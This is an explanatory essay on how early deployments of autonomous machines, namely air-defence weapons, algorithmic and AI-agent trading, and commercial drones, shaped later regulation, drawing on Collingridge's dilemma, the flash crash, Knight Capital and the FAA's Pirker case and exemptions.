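# How first deployments set precedents for acceptable machine autonomy

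## How a first deployment can become the rule

In the late 1970s, warships began to carry guns such as the American-made Phalanx, which in its fully automatic mode tracks and engages an incoming missile without a person choosing the target (Ingvild Bode, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, 2025). No treaty specified how much of that decision a machine could make. When governments took up the question at the United Nations in 2014, dozens of armed forces already used automated air defences, so diplomats had to decide what counted as adequate human control over weapons that had long been in service.

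Machines have since taken over decisions from people in share trading, driving, medicine and office work, and there too the rules have often come later. The more the first use shapes the later rule, the less choice the regulator may have left. This influence also matters to companies, which have reason to move fast if they expect their early conduct to become the standard, and to wait if they expect a crackdown.

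A *first deployment* is the first time a machine outside the laboratory makes decisions that a person used to make. It becomes a *fait accompli* if, by the time regulators decide, it is so established that undoing it would be more disruptive than accepting it. *Ratification* is a later rule, permit or ruling that legalises, with or without conditions, what deployers were already doing. A regulator may ratify a practice it could still have stopped because the evidence is good, so ratification does not prove that there was a fait accompli. A fait accompli can also go unratified, as automated air defences have for half a century.

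A *formal precedent* is a decision that later applicants can cite or rely on in law, such as an exemption, the classification of a medical device or a court ruling. A *practical precedent* is a habit, expectation or industry custom that isn't legally binding but shapes what later decision-makers treat as normal. Formal precedents are documented, but for practical ones an observer mostly has to infer from people's conduct what they had come to think acceptable, so claims about practical precedents are easy to make and hard to check.

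### Five routes from first use to accepted rule

A first deployment can become the rule most simply when no law forbids it. Using the machine is then lawful by default, and remains so unless opponents assemble a majority or secure a treaty. For example, Bode and Huelss (2018) observed in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that no specific international regulation covered autonomous weapons and that deploying them therefore remained permissible.

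An exemption can also become a template for later applicants. It excuses a named party from a rule that still binds everyone else, but the next company can learn from the successful application what evidence the regulator accepted and on what conditions. A regulator that refuses a similar request will have to explain why it treated the two differently. For example, American regulators exempted Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, from some federal vehicle standards, and later makers of such cars can model their applications on Zoox's.

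Industry custom matters mainly in negligence suits, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care and looks at what others in the trade do. The classic American case concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale came up. Each lost a barge off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning, but the only radio receivers on the tugs were private sets in poor repair, and neither captain heard it. Four other tows had already taken shelter, at least some of them because of a milder forecast that morning. The case raised the question of whether the tugs' owner could defend itself by showing that the trade had not generally adopted radio.

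Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) rejected that defence. Common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, Hand wrote, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He did not need to go that far, since on his own account there was no settled custom about radio receivers. One line supplied them and the others left it to their crews. If every operator of autonomous machines runs without some safeguard, each can cite the others in its defence, but a court may still find all of them careless. A single early adopter can also raise the standard for the rest, as Hand took the one line that had fitted radio receivers as showing that the others were too slack.

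A first deployment can also become the rule more slowly, as people come to depend on it. Users rearrange their work around the product and investors acquire a stake in it, so a rule that would once have inconvenienced one firm now takes something away from many people. Cars are a familiar example. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Some firms count on this dependence from the start, a strategy that the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship.

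Regulators may have to rely on the company or army that runs a machine to learn how it behaves in use. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used an attack drone, the Kargu-2, without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, although Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised the same drone as having an autonomous mode. Better information tends to come after accidents. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a profile of her research, Bode recalls that major failures of air-defence systems often brought more reports on how those systems operated. Outsiders therefore have a skewed sample, because they learn most about the machines that failed.

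### Collingridge's dilemma

A problem of timing underlies several of these routes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

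Collingridge's own example was the car. In Marvin Croy's retelling, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), anyone could have altered the car's design cheaply in 1908, but no one could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. By the time the harms were plain, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing harms the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the difficulty of changing an established technology the control horn. Writers on AI now cite him often. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the dilemma and observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

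A first deployment affects both sides of Collingridge's dilemma, because it produces the knowledge that regulators lacked and also starts the growth of the interests that will later resist them. Its size and form therefore matter. Collingridge thought prediction would fail, so his less noticed advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that their mistakes show up quickly, do little harm while they last, and take little to undo. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping other options open. Genus and Stirling give the example of many small units of production, which leave more room to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

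Croy found a flaw in this. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, as Collingridge admitted, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. But the right amount depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can predict. Croy argued that if ignorance were complete, developers would have no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. I think the objection succeeds against the strict version of the theory, but most of the practical advice still holds because ignorance is rarely complete.

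*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but far from absolute. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. They also did well in fields such as civil aviation, where a few competent organisations build precaution into equipment and training. They struggled when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries. The review also qualifies the idea of the fait accompli. Advocates of control often lose at first, but as an activity grows, its harms become harder to deny and the case for a rule gets stronger, though so do the interests opposed to it. This delay is too long when the damage is sudden or irreversible.

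### Practice as a source of norms: the weapons case

In Collingridge's account, by the time regulators know what they want, it has become hard to achieve. Bode and Huelss describe a less visible effect, in which early use changes what people want. Scholars of international relations had mostly studied norms (shared standards of appropriate conduct) as products of open debate, in which campaigners persuade governments to adopt a standard that then guides behaviour. Bode and Huelss argued that norms also develop through routine work, as armed forces design, test, train with and use a weapon.

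Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation, such as speed or efficiency. They argue that procedures shape fundamental norms, whereas the usual assumption is that procedures carry them out. Everyone may agree that humans must control the use of force, but that requirement is vague, and operators' daily practice defines what it means. Once one military gains an advantage from a faster procedure, others feel pressure to adopt it, and it starts to look normal.

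The main example in the 2018 article is the American drone programme. Drone use by a handful of states did not create customary international law, which requires widespread state practice and a belief that the law demands or allows it. Yet the strikes created a status quo that was harder to challenge, and the article cites a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. The poll shows that the public accepted the strikes, but not that they did so because the strikes were already happening, since voters may have approved of killing suspected terrorists by any means.

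In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Tom Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, a class of weapon that at least 89 militaries use, and examined failures in which four systems had brought down airliners or friendly aircraft. Designers had automated these systems because people were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Operators gradually went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They had little to do for long stretches, then perhaps a few seconds to approve or stop an attack, and they often could not follow how the system had classified a target. The accidents led to some changes in tactics but to no general rethinking of the operator's role. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of use had made a reduced role seem acceptable before any government defended it in public.

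The catalogue and the accident studies are good evidence that the operator's job shrank. They are weaker evidence that this became a norm, because Bode and Watts describe the norm as tacit, and a tacit norm is hard to distinguish from inattention. Fast missiles may instead have persuaded states that automation was necessary, in which case they accepted it for that reason and habit played little part. Governments have also repeatedly endorsed human oversight in declarations, so practice has not abolished the principle. Bode's 2025 claim that patterns of use settle what the principle requires in detail is easier to defend. On November 21, 2026, UN talks ended with a pledge to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years, but The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome and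 that the agreement left open whether the rules will be binding.

### Four outcomes and three checks

When authorities eventually make a rule, they can treat the first deployment in four ways. They may *ratify it as it stood*, making existing practice lawful without requiring significant changes. They may *ratify it with conditions*, letting the practice continue if deployers alter it, as carmakers had to when emissions limits came in. They may *contain* it, allowing it only within limits that stop it from spreading, such as one district, one use or a fixed number of machines. Or they may *reverse* it by withdrawing permission or banning the practice. Conditions and containment overlap, but a deployment counts as contained if deployers who comply still cannot expand. Automated air defence has had none of these outcomes so far, because no binding international rule covers it.

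Neither form of ratification shows why the regulator agreed. A regulator who gives in because the system is already deployed may sign the same document as one persuaded by good evidence, and both will say that the evidence persuaded them. Three checks help to tell these cases apart.

One way to check whether a deployment shaped the rule is to look at what the regulator wanted beforehand. Draft rules, consultation papers and early warnings to companies show the regulator's position before the deployment had users. If that position later changed, the next step is to find out whether the accident figures or the number of customers changed in between. A regulator that favoured the technology all along did not need an existing deployment to persuade it. This check works badly for weapons, because the governments that would write the rules also bought the systems.

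The text of a rule often shows more clearly whether it was based on existing practice. Evidence of safety might justify allowing a machine to operate, but it will seldom justify every detail of how the first company operated it. If a rule repeats those details and no study supports them, they probably came from existing practice. For example, suppose a future weapons treaty accepted a few seconds to veto a machine's action as sufficient human control. The accident studies don't support that figure, so the obvious explanation would be that current systems allow about that long.

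The remaining check is to compare the place that deployed first with others that had similar needs and the same evidence but no deployment of their own. If they adopted the same rule, the evidence probably explains the decision; if they chose something stricter, local dependence becomes the better explanation. Bode and Huelss counted 22 countries calling for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons in November 2017, and none of the major developers was among them. This fits the view that having such weapons shapes a state's opinion of them, but it would also be expected if the states with the greatest military need for the weapons both build them and refuse to ban them. The check therefore depends on how well the places are matched.

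## Automated trading, from the 1970s to today

Financial markets handed decisions to machines earlier than most civilian fields and, unlike air defence, came to have detailed, binding rules. Suppose a pension fund decides to sell a million shares. A person makes that decision, but selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's broker passes the order to an execution algorithm. The algorithm splits the order into small pieces and chooses the timing, size, minimum price and exchange for each. High-frequency trading firms leave more to the machine. Their staff write a strategy and cap the losses, and the program chooses every trade, including whether to buy or sell. European law covers both kinds, treating trading as algorithmic if a computer sets details such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement, but not if it only chooses the venue.

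### How electronic venues became lawful

In 1975, people still traded most American shares by hand on exchange floors. That year Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, to build a national market system. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a consultation paper, Congress had found that new data processing and communications techniques could make markets more efficient.

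Private electronic venues were already appearing. Instinet, founded in 1969, let institutions trade with one another through terminals. American law required exchanges to register and police their members, which suited a trading floor better than a computer network. SEC staff therefore dealt with each new venue individually, writing to the operator that they would not recommend enforcement if it stayed unregistered. Each letter protected only the firm that had asked for it, but other firms could read it and design their systems to match.

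In 1998 the SEC gave these venues a legal category with Regulation ATS, short for alternative trading systems. Such a system meets the statutory definition of an exchange, but the SEC exempts it if the operator registers as a broker and meets further conditions. Most operators were already registered brokers, so the regulation largely codified the arrangement that the letters had built up. In 2010 these venues handled almost 19 per cent of American share volume but, unlike exchanges, still did not have to file their rule changes for approval or watch their own markets for abuse.

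The SEC went further in 2005 with Regulation NMS. An older rule had stopped markets from trading at a price worse than the best one displayed elsewhere, even when the better quote belonged to a floor trader who might take many seconds to answer. The new regulation kept this protection only for quotes that a machine could fill at once. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which had traded its listed stocks mainly by hand, began to offer fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006. Its average time to fill a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 to 25.1 per cent as business moved to rival venues.

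The SEC called Regulation NMS an important impetus for the NYSE's move toward automated trading. Congress had wanted more automation since 1975, and nearly everyone who commented on the 2005 rule thought that protecting manual quotes was seriously outdated. The SEC was following a trend, since Nasdaq's stocks had long traded electronically, but it also pushed the largest remaining trading floor to automate.

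### High-frequency trading and naked access

The SEC knew less about who was using these fast markets. High-frequency firms trade with their own money, hold each position very briefly and place huge numbers of orders, most of which they cancel. Many rent space for their servers beside the exchange's own computers to save fractions of a second. The SEC wrote in January 2010 that estimates of their trading "typically are 50% of total volume or higher", but admitted that the term "high-frequency trading" had no clear definition. The consultancy newsletter *High Frequency Trading* (Brattle, 2011) gives one estimate for 2010 of 56 per cent of American share trading by value and 38 per cent of European.

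These high-frequency firms had largely replaced the specialists, human dealers on the exchange floor who had privileges there and, in return, duties to support orderly trading. High-frequency firms generally had neither. In its consultation, the SEC asked whether to give them similar duties and whether to require orders to stay open for a minimum time, such as one second, before traders could cancel them. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, was still asking that September whether such firms should "fall entirely outside the regime for regulated entities". According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010), she said that many of them sent 90 or more orders for each trade they completed. By then other investors relied on these firms to take the opposite side of their trades, and a rule that drove them away might have made trading more expensive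 for everyone. The SEC never adopted the minimum time for orders.

The SEC did act against *naked access*. Only an exchange's members, usually brokers, may send it orders, but some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, skipping the broker's checks to save time. If a customer's program went wrong, the broker was responsible for trades it had never seen. Langton (2010), in *SEC bans 'unfiltered' access to markets*, reported that Schapiro compared the practice to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license".

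The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of American share volume. In January 2010, the SEC nevertheless proposed to end the practice, on the same day that it issued the consultation paper. Widespread use alone had not made naked access irreversible. Ending it caused little disruption, because the same firms could keep trading through the same brokers with a short delay for checks.

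### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Four months later, prices on American markets collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's execution algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also weighed price and time.

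High-frequency firms and others bought the first contracts. High-frequency firms do not hold positions for long, so by 2.41 they were selling too. Their selling raised trading volume, and the fund's algorithm, which tracked only volume, sold faster even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one fourteen-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Meanwhile, arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

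At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the futures price began to recover. Individual shares took longer. Many firms' systems had paused automatically for staff checks after the sharp price moves. With those firms' quotes gone, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000 at which no dealer had expected to trade. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

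People disagreed about the cause. In a survey that June, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". *The Flash Crash*, a study that cites the survey, used the exchange's records of each trader's activity and concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash. They had traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, keeping small inventories and trading in high volume. This is consistent with the joint report, because programs that behaved normally could still make a fall worse once a very large seller arrived. American prosecutors later added another factor when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been placing large E-mini orders that day with no intention of filling them. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

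The pause may matter more to the question of autonomy than what caused the fall. Prices were moving too fast for anyone to approve or veto individual orders, and a second automatic system ended the fall by stopping the others for five seconds. The pause was an early form of what later sections call a step-back trigger, and regulators based most of their response on the same idea.

### The new limits, and Knight Capital's 45 minutes

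The SEC's first quick fixes, according to ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, included a ban on stub quotes, circuit breakers for individual shares and clearer rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel. From 2013, price bands replaced the single-share circuit breakers. A share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of that average. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

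In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the rule on naked access that it had proposed in January. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they go out. The controls must be able to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. However, each broker sets its own thresholds, and the law requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed". Regulation SCI, which followed in 2014, requires exchanges, large alternative trading systems and clearing houses to test their computers, keep backups and report failures, but it does not apply to trading firms.

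The market access rule had its first serious test on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares, had updated the software that routed its customers' orders to take part in a new NYSE programme for retail investors. According to the SEC's order, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran a disused function that kept sending orders because it could not detect that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the order, as quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million and stayed in business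 only because outside investors rescued it.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. The SEC found that an internal system had sent 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Like the air-defence operators whom Bode and Watts studied, they could not work out what the machine was doing in the time available. Knight also lacked a simple automatic check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

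The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule had failed to prevent the accident because it relied on brokers to judge their own controls, and Knight had judged badly. But it worked well for assigning responsibility. Knight could not blame the software or an absent customer, and the SEC did not have to prove that anyone had intended harm. Knight remained free to let a program send orders without human approval, both under the rule and after the penalty.

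### Regulation AT and the European alternative

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have demanded more of many firms before they could trade futures by algorithm. They would have had to register, install risk controls, test their programs and keep their source code where the CFTC could inspect it without a subpoena. The source code clause drew the fiercest opposition, because a trading firm's code is its most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020, replacing it with a short set of principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading but leave the details to the exchanges.

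The European Union had by then adopted stricter rules. Its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its regulator, test each algorithm before using it, and set limits on the orders it can send. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. High-frequency firms need a licence and must keep records of every order, including cancelled ones. A firm that uses an algorithm to make markets must sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for part of the day, a weaker version of the old specialists' duties.

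Europe adopted several of the ideas that American regulators had raised and dropped, although high-frequency firms already did more than a third of its share trading. Regulators can evidently impose new duties on an established industry. The extent of those duties seems to have depended more on politics, and on how hard the firms fought over particular clauses, than on their share of the market. But MiFID II does not require a person to approve an order either.

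### Did regulators accept the autonomy itself?

On the whole they did. Every rule described so far limits what an algorithm can do, limits how far the damage can spread, or specifies which firm is responsible. None reserves a decision for a human. Of the four outcomes set out earlier, this is ratification with conditions, except that the practice of naked access was reversed.

It is less clear whether early deployment caused the acceptance. The record before 2005 counts against this, because Congress and the SEC favoured electronic trading from the start and did not need an established industry to win them over. The evidence is stronger that early deployment shaped the particular form automation took. The SEC learned the size of high-frequency trading only after it had become what the agency called "a dominant component of the current market structure". It then raised several restrictions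 that would have changed how these firms worked, but the ones it adopted left their business mostly intact. A regulator deciding in 2000 whether to let unlicensed firms replace the specialists might have required more of them. No comparison can settle the point, because no large stock market kept its human dealers and rejected automation.

Defenders of the outcome reply that automation made trading cheaper and that this was reason enough to accept it. Part of the support comes from interested parties, such as the hedge fund lobby Managed Funds Association (2010), whose material for the SEC included a commentary entitled *How High Frequency Trading Benefits All Investors*. The SEC was more careful, saying that its figures on speed and volume were not meant to show whether long-term investors were better or worse off. The best evidence comes from *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*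 (2011), in which Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used the NYSE's automation of its quotes in 2003, which was done a few stocks at a time. As each group of stocks was automated, algorithmic trading in it increased and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, mainly for large companies.

That argument supports automated quoting better than it supports everything that came with it. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), examined message records from the London Stock Exchange and found that races between firms to act first on the same information made up about a fifth of trading volume and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They estimated that a market designed to remove these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Regulators could therefore have kept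 most of the savings from automated quoting while refusing the contest over speed, but they accepted both because the two had arrived together.

### AI agents that trade for retail customers

Before 2026, few ordinary investors had a program trading on their behalf. The American broker Public began offering AI agents on 31 March of that year, Robinhood let customers connect their own agents on 27 May, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). At the end of September, Robinhood offered ready-made agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can type an order to buy $200 of Ford shares, or tell the agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for the earlier version, according to Roberts's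 *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

Robinhood gives each agent a separate account, so the agent can lose only the money the customer has put there, and lets customers limit the size of its trades. Customers can also choose to make the agent ask before each transaction. A customer who leaves an agent running overnight probably has nobody watching it, unlike a professional trading firm, which employs people to watch its algorithms.

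Existing law covers some of the risks. The broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must check it under the market access rule, as it would a person's order, and the price bands apply to every trade. These limits protect the market from a runaway program but do little for a customer whose agent makes many small, bad trades well within them. Checks on single orders also don't prevent many agents built on the same few models from selling at the same moment, which would resemble the flash crash more than Knight's failure.

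Responsibility is the harder problem. The market access rule made Knight responsible for its own router. When Robinhood opened its platform to customers' agents, it classed them as third-party tools that it did not control, supervise or audit. That description is harder to defend for agents that Robinhood supplies itself, but the company says that hosting them is not financial advice and that acting on their suggestions is like acting on suggestions from a friend or the internet. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on this. If Robinhood's position goes unchallenged for long enough, other brokers may copy it and customers may come to expect nothing better, which would make it a precedent in practice.

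American regulators have mostly pointed to rules they already had. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, said in January that its rules were meant to be technology neutral and continued to apply, and that its observations on AI agents created no new requirements (FINRA, 2026). A few months earlier, the law firm Debevoise had warned in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that brokers and advisers using agents without meaningful human oversight faced significant compliance risk under the existing rules. That warning concerned agents that firms use in their own work, so a broker that treats the agent as the customer's tool can argue that the warning does not apply. The SEC and the CFTC were developing frameworks for AI in July, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026).

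In a letter of 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives put 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had given any broker or AI developer formal approval or guidance before the launch, whether using an outside agent reduced a broker's duties to its customer, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. They requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that date, a blogger looked for a public reply and found none, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). Robinhood released its ready-made agents the following month.

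One question was whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approval procedures. Robinhood's product already has a version of all three. If the SEC eventually makes these safeguards the standard, with approval optional, and has no evidence that this arrangement protects customers, it will probably have copied the standard from Robinhood's product.

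European and British regulators have also relied on general duties. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI.

India's regulator, SEBI, has been more specific. In February 2025 it issued a circular requiring brokers to get an exchange's approval for the algorithms they offer to retail investors, and orders from those algorithms to carry an identifying tag. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in August 2026 that regulated firms would remain responsible for the AI tools they use, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026). In November he promised detailed guidelines soon, with a "human-in-the-loop" for critical decisions,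 according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). If SEBI counts an ordinary purchase of shares as critical, Indian investors will have to approve trades that an American customer's agent can already make overnight.

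## Civilian drones, 2007 to December 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, refused commercial drones while they were still uncommon, whereas the SEC learned how large high-frequency trading had become only after the industry had grown. In February 2007 the FAA announced that no one could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. The type of authority required depended on who was flying, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Public bodies such as the armed forces could apply for certificates, and the FAA had granted more than 50 in two years. Hobbyists could rely on a 1981 circular that advised them to keep model aircraft below 400 feet. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as for any other aircraft, but the FAA was giving drones only experimental ones. It had issued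 five, and their holders could not fly for pay, which in effect banned photographers from using drones to take pictures for sale.

The FAA knew that some businesses were already flying drones, relying on the hobby circular, and told them that they were mistaken. It also announced a safety review of a possible new category for drones that were small, slow and always within the operator's sight. Drones in this category might not need an airworthiness certificate. The FAA adopted a similar rule nine years later.

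Drones became cheap enough for anyone to buy at a hobby shop. By March 2014 the FAA had permitted no commercial drone flights outside the Arctic. Yet people had already used drones to film scenes for *The Wolf of Wall Street*, cover sport for ESPN, inspect oilfield equipment, map farmland and photograph houses for estate agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge's Refusal to Fine Drone Operator Seen Spur to More Commercial Flying* (2014). The FAA insisted that there were "no shades of gray" in its regulations, but it struggled to enforce them.

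The FAA did pursue some operators. SkyPan, which took aerial photographs for corporate clients, flew drones over New York and Chicago without authorisation between 2012 and 2014. The FAA proposed a fine of about $2 million in 2015 and settled for $200,000 in January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*). By then a general rule had made much commercial drone photography lawful.

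### The Pirker case

The FAA's first fine against a drone operator tested whether the agency had any authority over small drones. On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a foam-winged model weighing less than 5 pounds around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. The FAA fined him $10,000, alleging that he flew as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500, through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge.

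The FAA charged Pirker with careless or reckless operation of an aircraft. Pirker replied that no regulation covered his model aircraft and that the 2007 notice was only non-binding policy. According to Hogan Lovells (2014), the FAA answered that the ban on reckless flying applied to every aircraft even if the notice was not binding. This argument was a sound defense of the fine, but it meant the case would probably not decide whether the FAA could ban commercial flights by notice.

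Appeals against FAA penalties go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), where an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, dismissed the fine on 6 March 2014. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class, so Pirker's model was not an "aircraft" under the regulation. Otherwise, he wrote, the FAA could regulate someone throwing a paper plane. If the ruling had stood, operators could lawfully have flown small drones for pay on their own terms until the FAA wrote a proper rule. The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the ruling.

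The full NTSB reversed the ruling in November 2014. *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) relied on the statute, which defines an aircraft as anything built or used for flight. The definition makes no exception for models or for aircraft without a pilot on board, so the ban on reckless flying applied to Pirker. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had been reckless, but it never took place. In January 2015 Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 without admitting guilt, according to Insurance Journal's *Drone Pilot Who Challenged FAA Authority Settles* (2015).

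The board's decision set a formal precedent that a small drone is an aircraft and its operator must fly it safely, but it did not decide whether the 2007 notice had legal force. The precedent was enough for the FAA, which could now write rules for small drones without much fear that a court would treat them as toys rather than aircraft.

### From six film crews to a general rule

In a 2012 statute, Congress ordered the FAA to bring drones into American airspace by 2015. Section 333 of that statute allowed low-risk flights to begin before the general rules were ready. On 25 September 2014 the FAA used it to exempt six film and television companies from some of its flight rules. The Motion Picture Association of America had organised their applications, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014).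 Film crews had flown drones for years in other countries (Fortune, 2014), so there was some foreign experience to draw on.

One of the six was Astraeus Aerial, which had built its own camera drone with eight rotors. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2014) to Astraeus contains 35 conditions, the first 20 of which the company had proposed. Astraeus could fly only on closed sets, among people who had agreed to the risk. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight, and the machine took over only when something failed. If it lost its radio link or GPS signal, it had to return to a chosen spot and land. The FAA refused Astraeus's request to fly at night because the company had not shown that its crew could see the drone and obstacles under film lighting. In a clear early case of a step-back trigger, Astraeus had to report any accident or flight outside the permitted area to the FAA and stop flying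 until the agency had reviewed it.

Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, said the exemptions covered those six companies and not a whole class of production, according to Next TV's *FAA OKs Exemptions for TV/Movie Drone Use*. This was legally correct, but the exemptions soon became a template. Forty other businesses were waiting for exemptions, and the FAA publicly encouraged other trade associations to prepare safety manuals for their members, as the film industry had done. In a later grant, for aerial data collection, the FAA justified its decision by citing earlier exemptions, starting with Astraeus's, that were "similar in all material respects". When the airline pilots' union objected that another application did not explain how the operator would keep other aircraft away, the FAA replied that keeping the drone in sight and below 400 feet was enough. Later applicants could therefore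 succeed by resembling Astraeus, without producing much new evidence.

The general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. It lets anyone with the right certificate fly a small drone for business without an exemption. The table compares its main limits, as set out in the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), with the conditions Astraeus had accepted two years earlier.

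| | Astraeus exemption, 2014 | Part 107, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds |
| Height | 400 feet | 400 feet, or within 400 feet of a taller structure |
| Line of sight | Required, with a separate observer | Required, observer optional |
| Speed | 50 knots | 87 knots |
| People underneath | Consenting film staff only | Participants, or people under cover |
| Time of day | Daylight | Daylight, or twilight with lights |
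| Visibility | 3 miles | 3 miles |
| Pilot | Private pilot's licence, medical certificate, 25 hours flying drones | Aged 16 or over, knowledge test (or existing pilot's licence and online course), security check |
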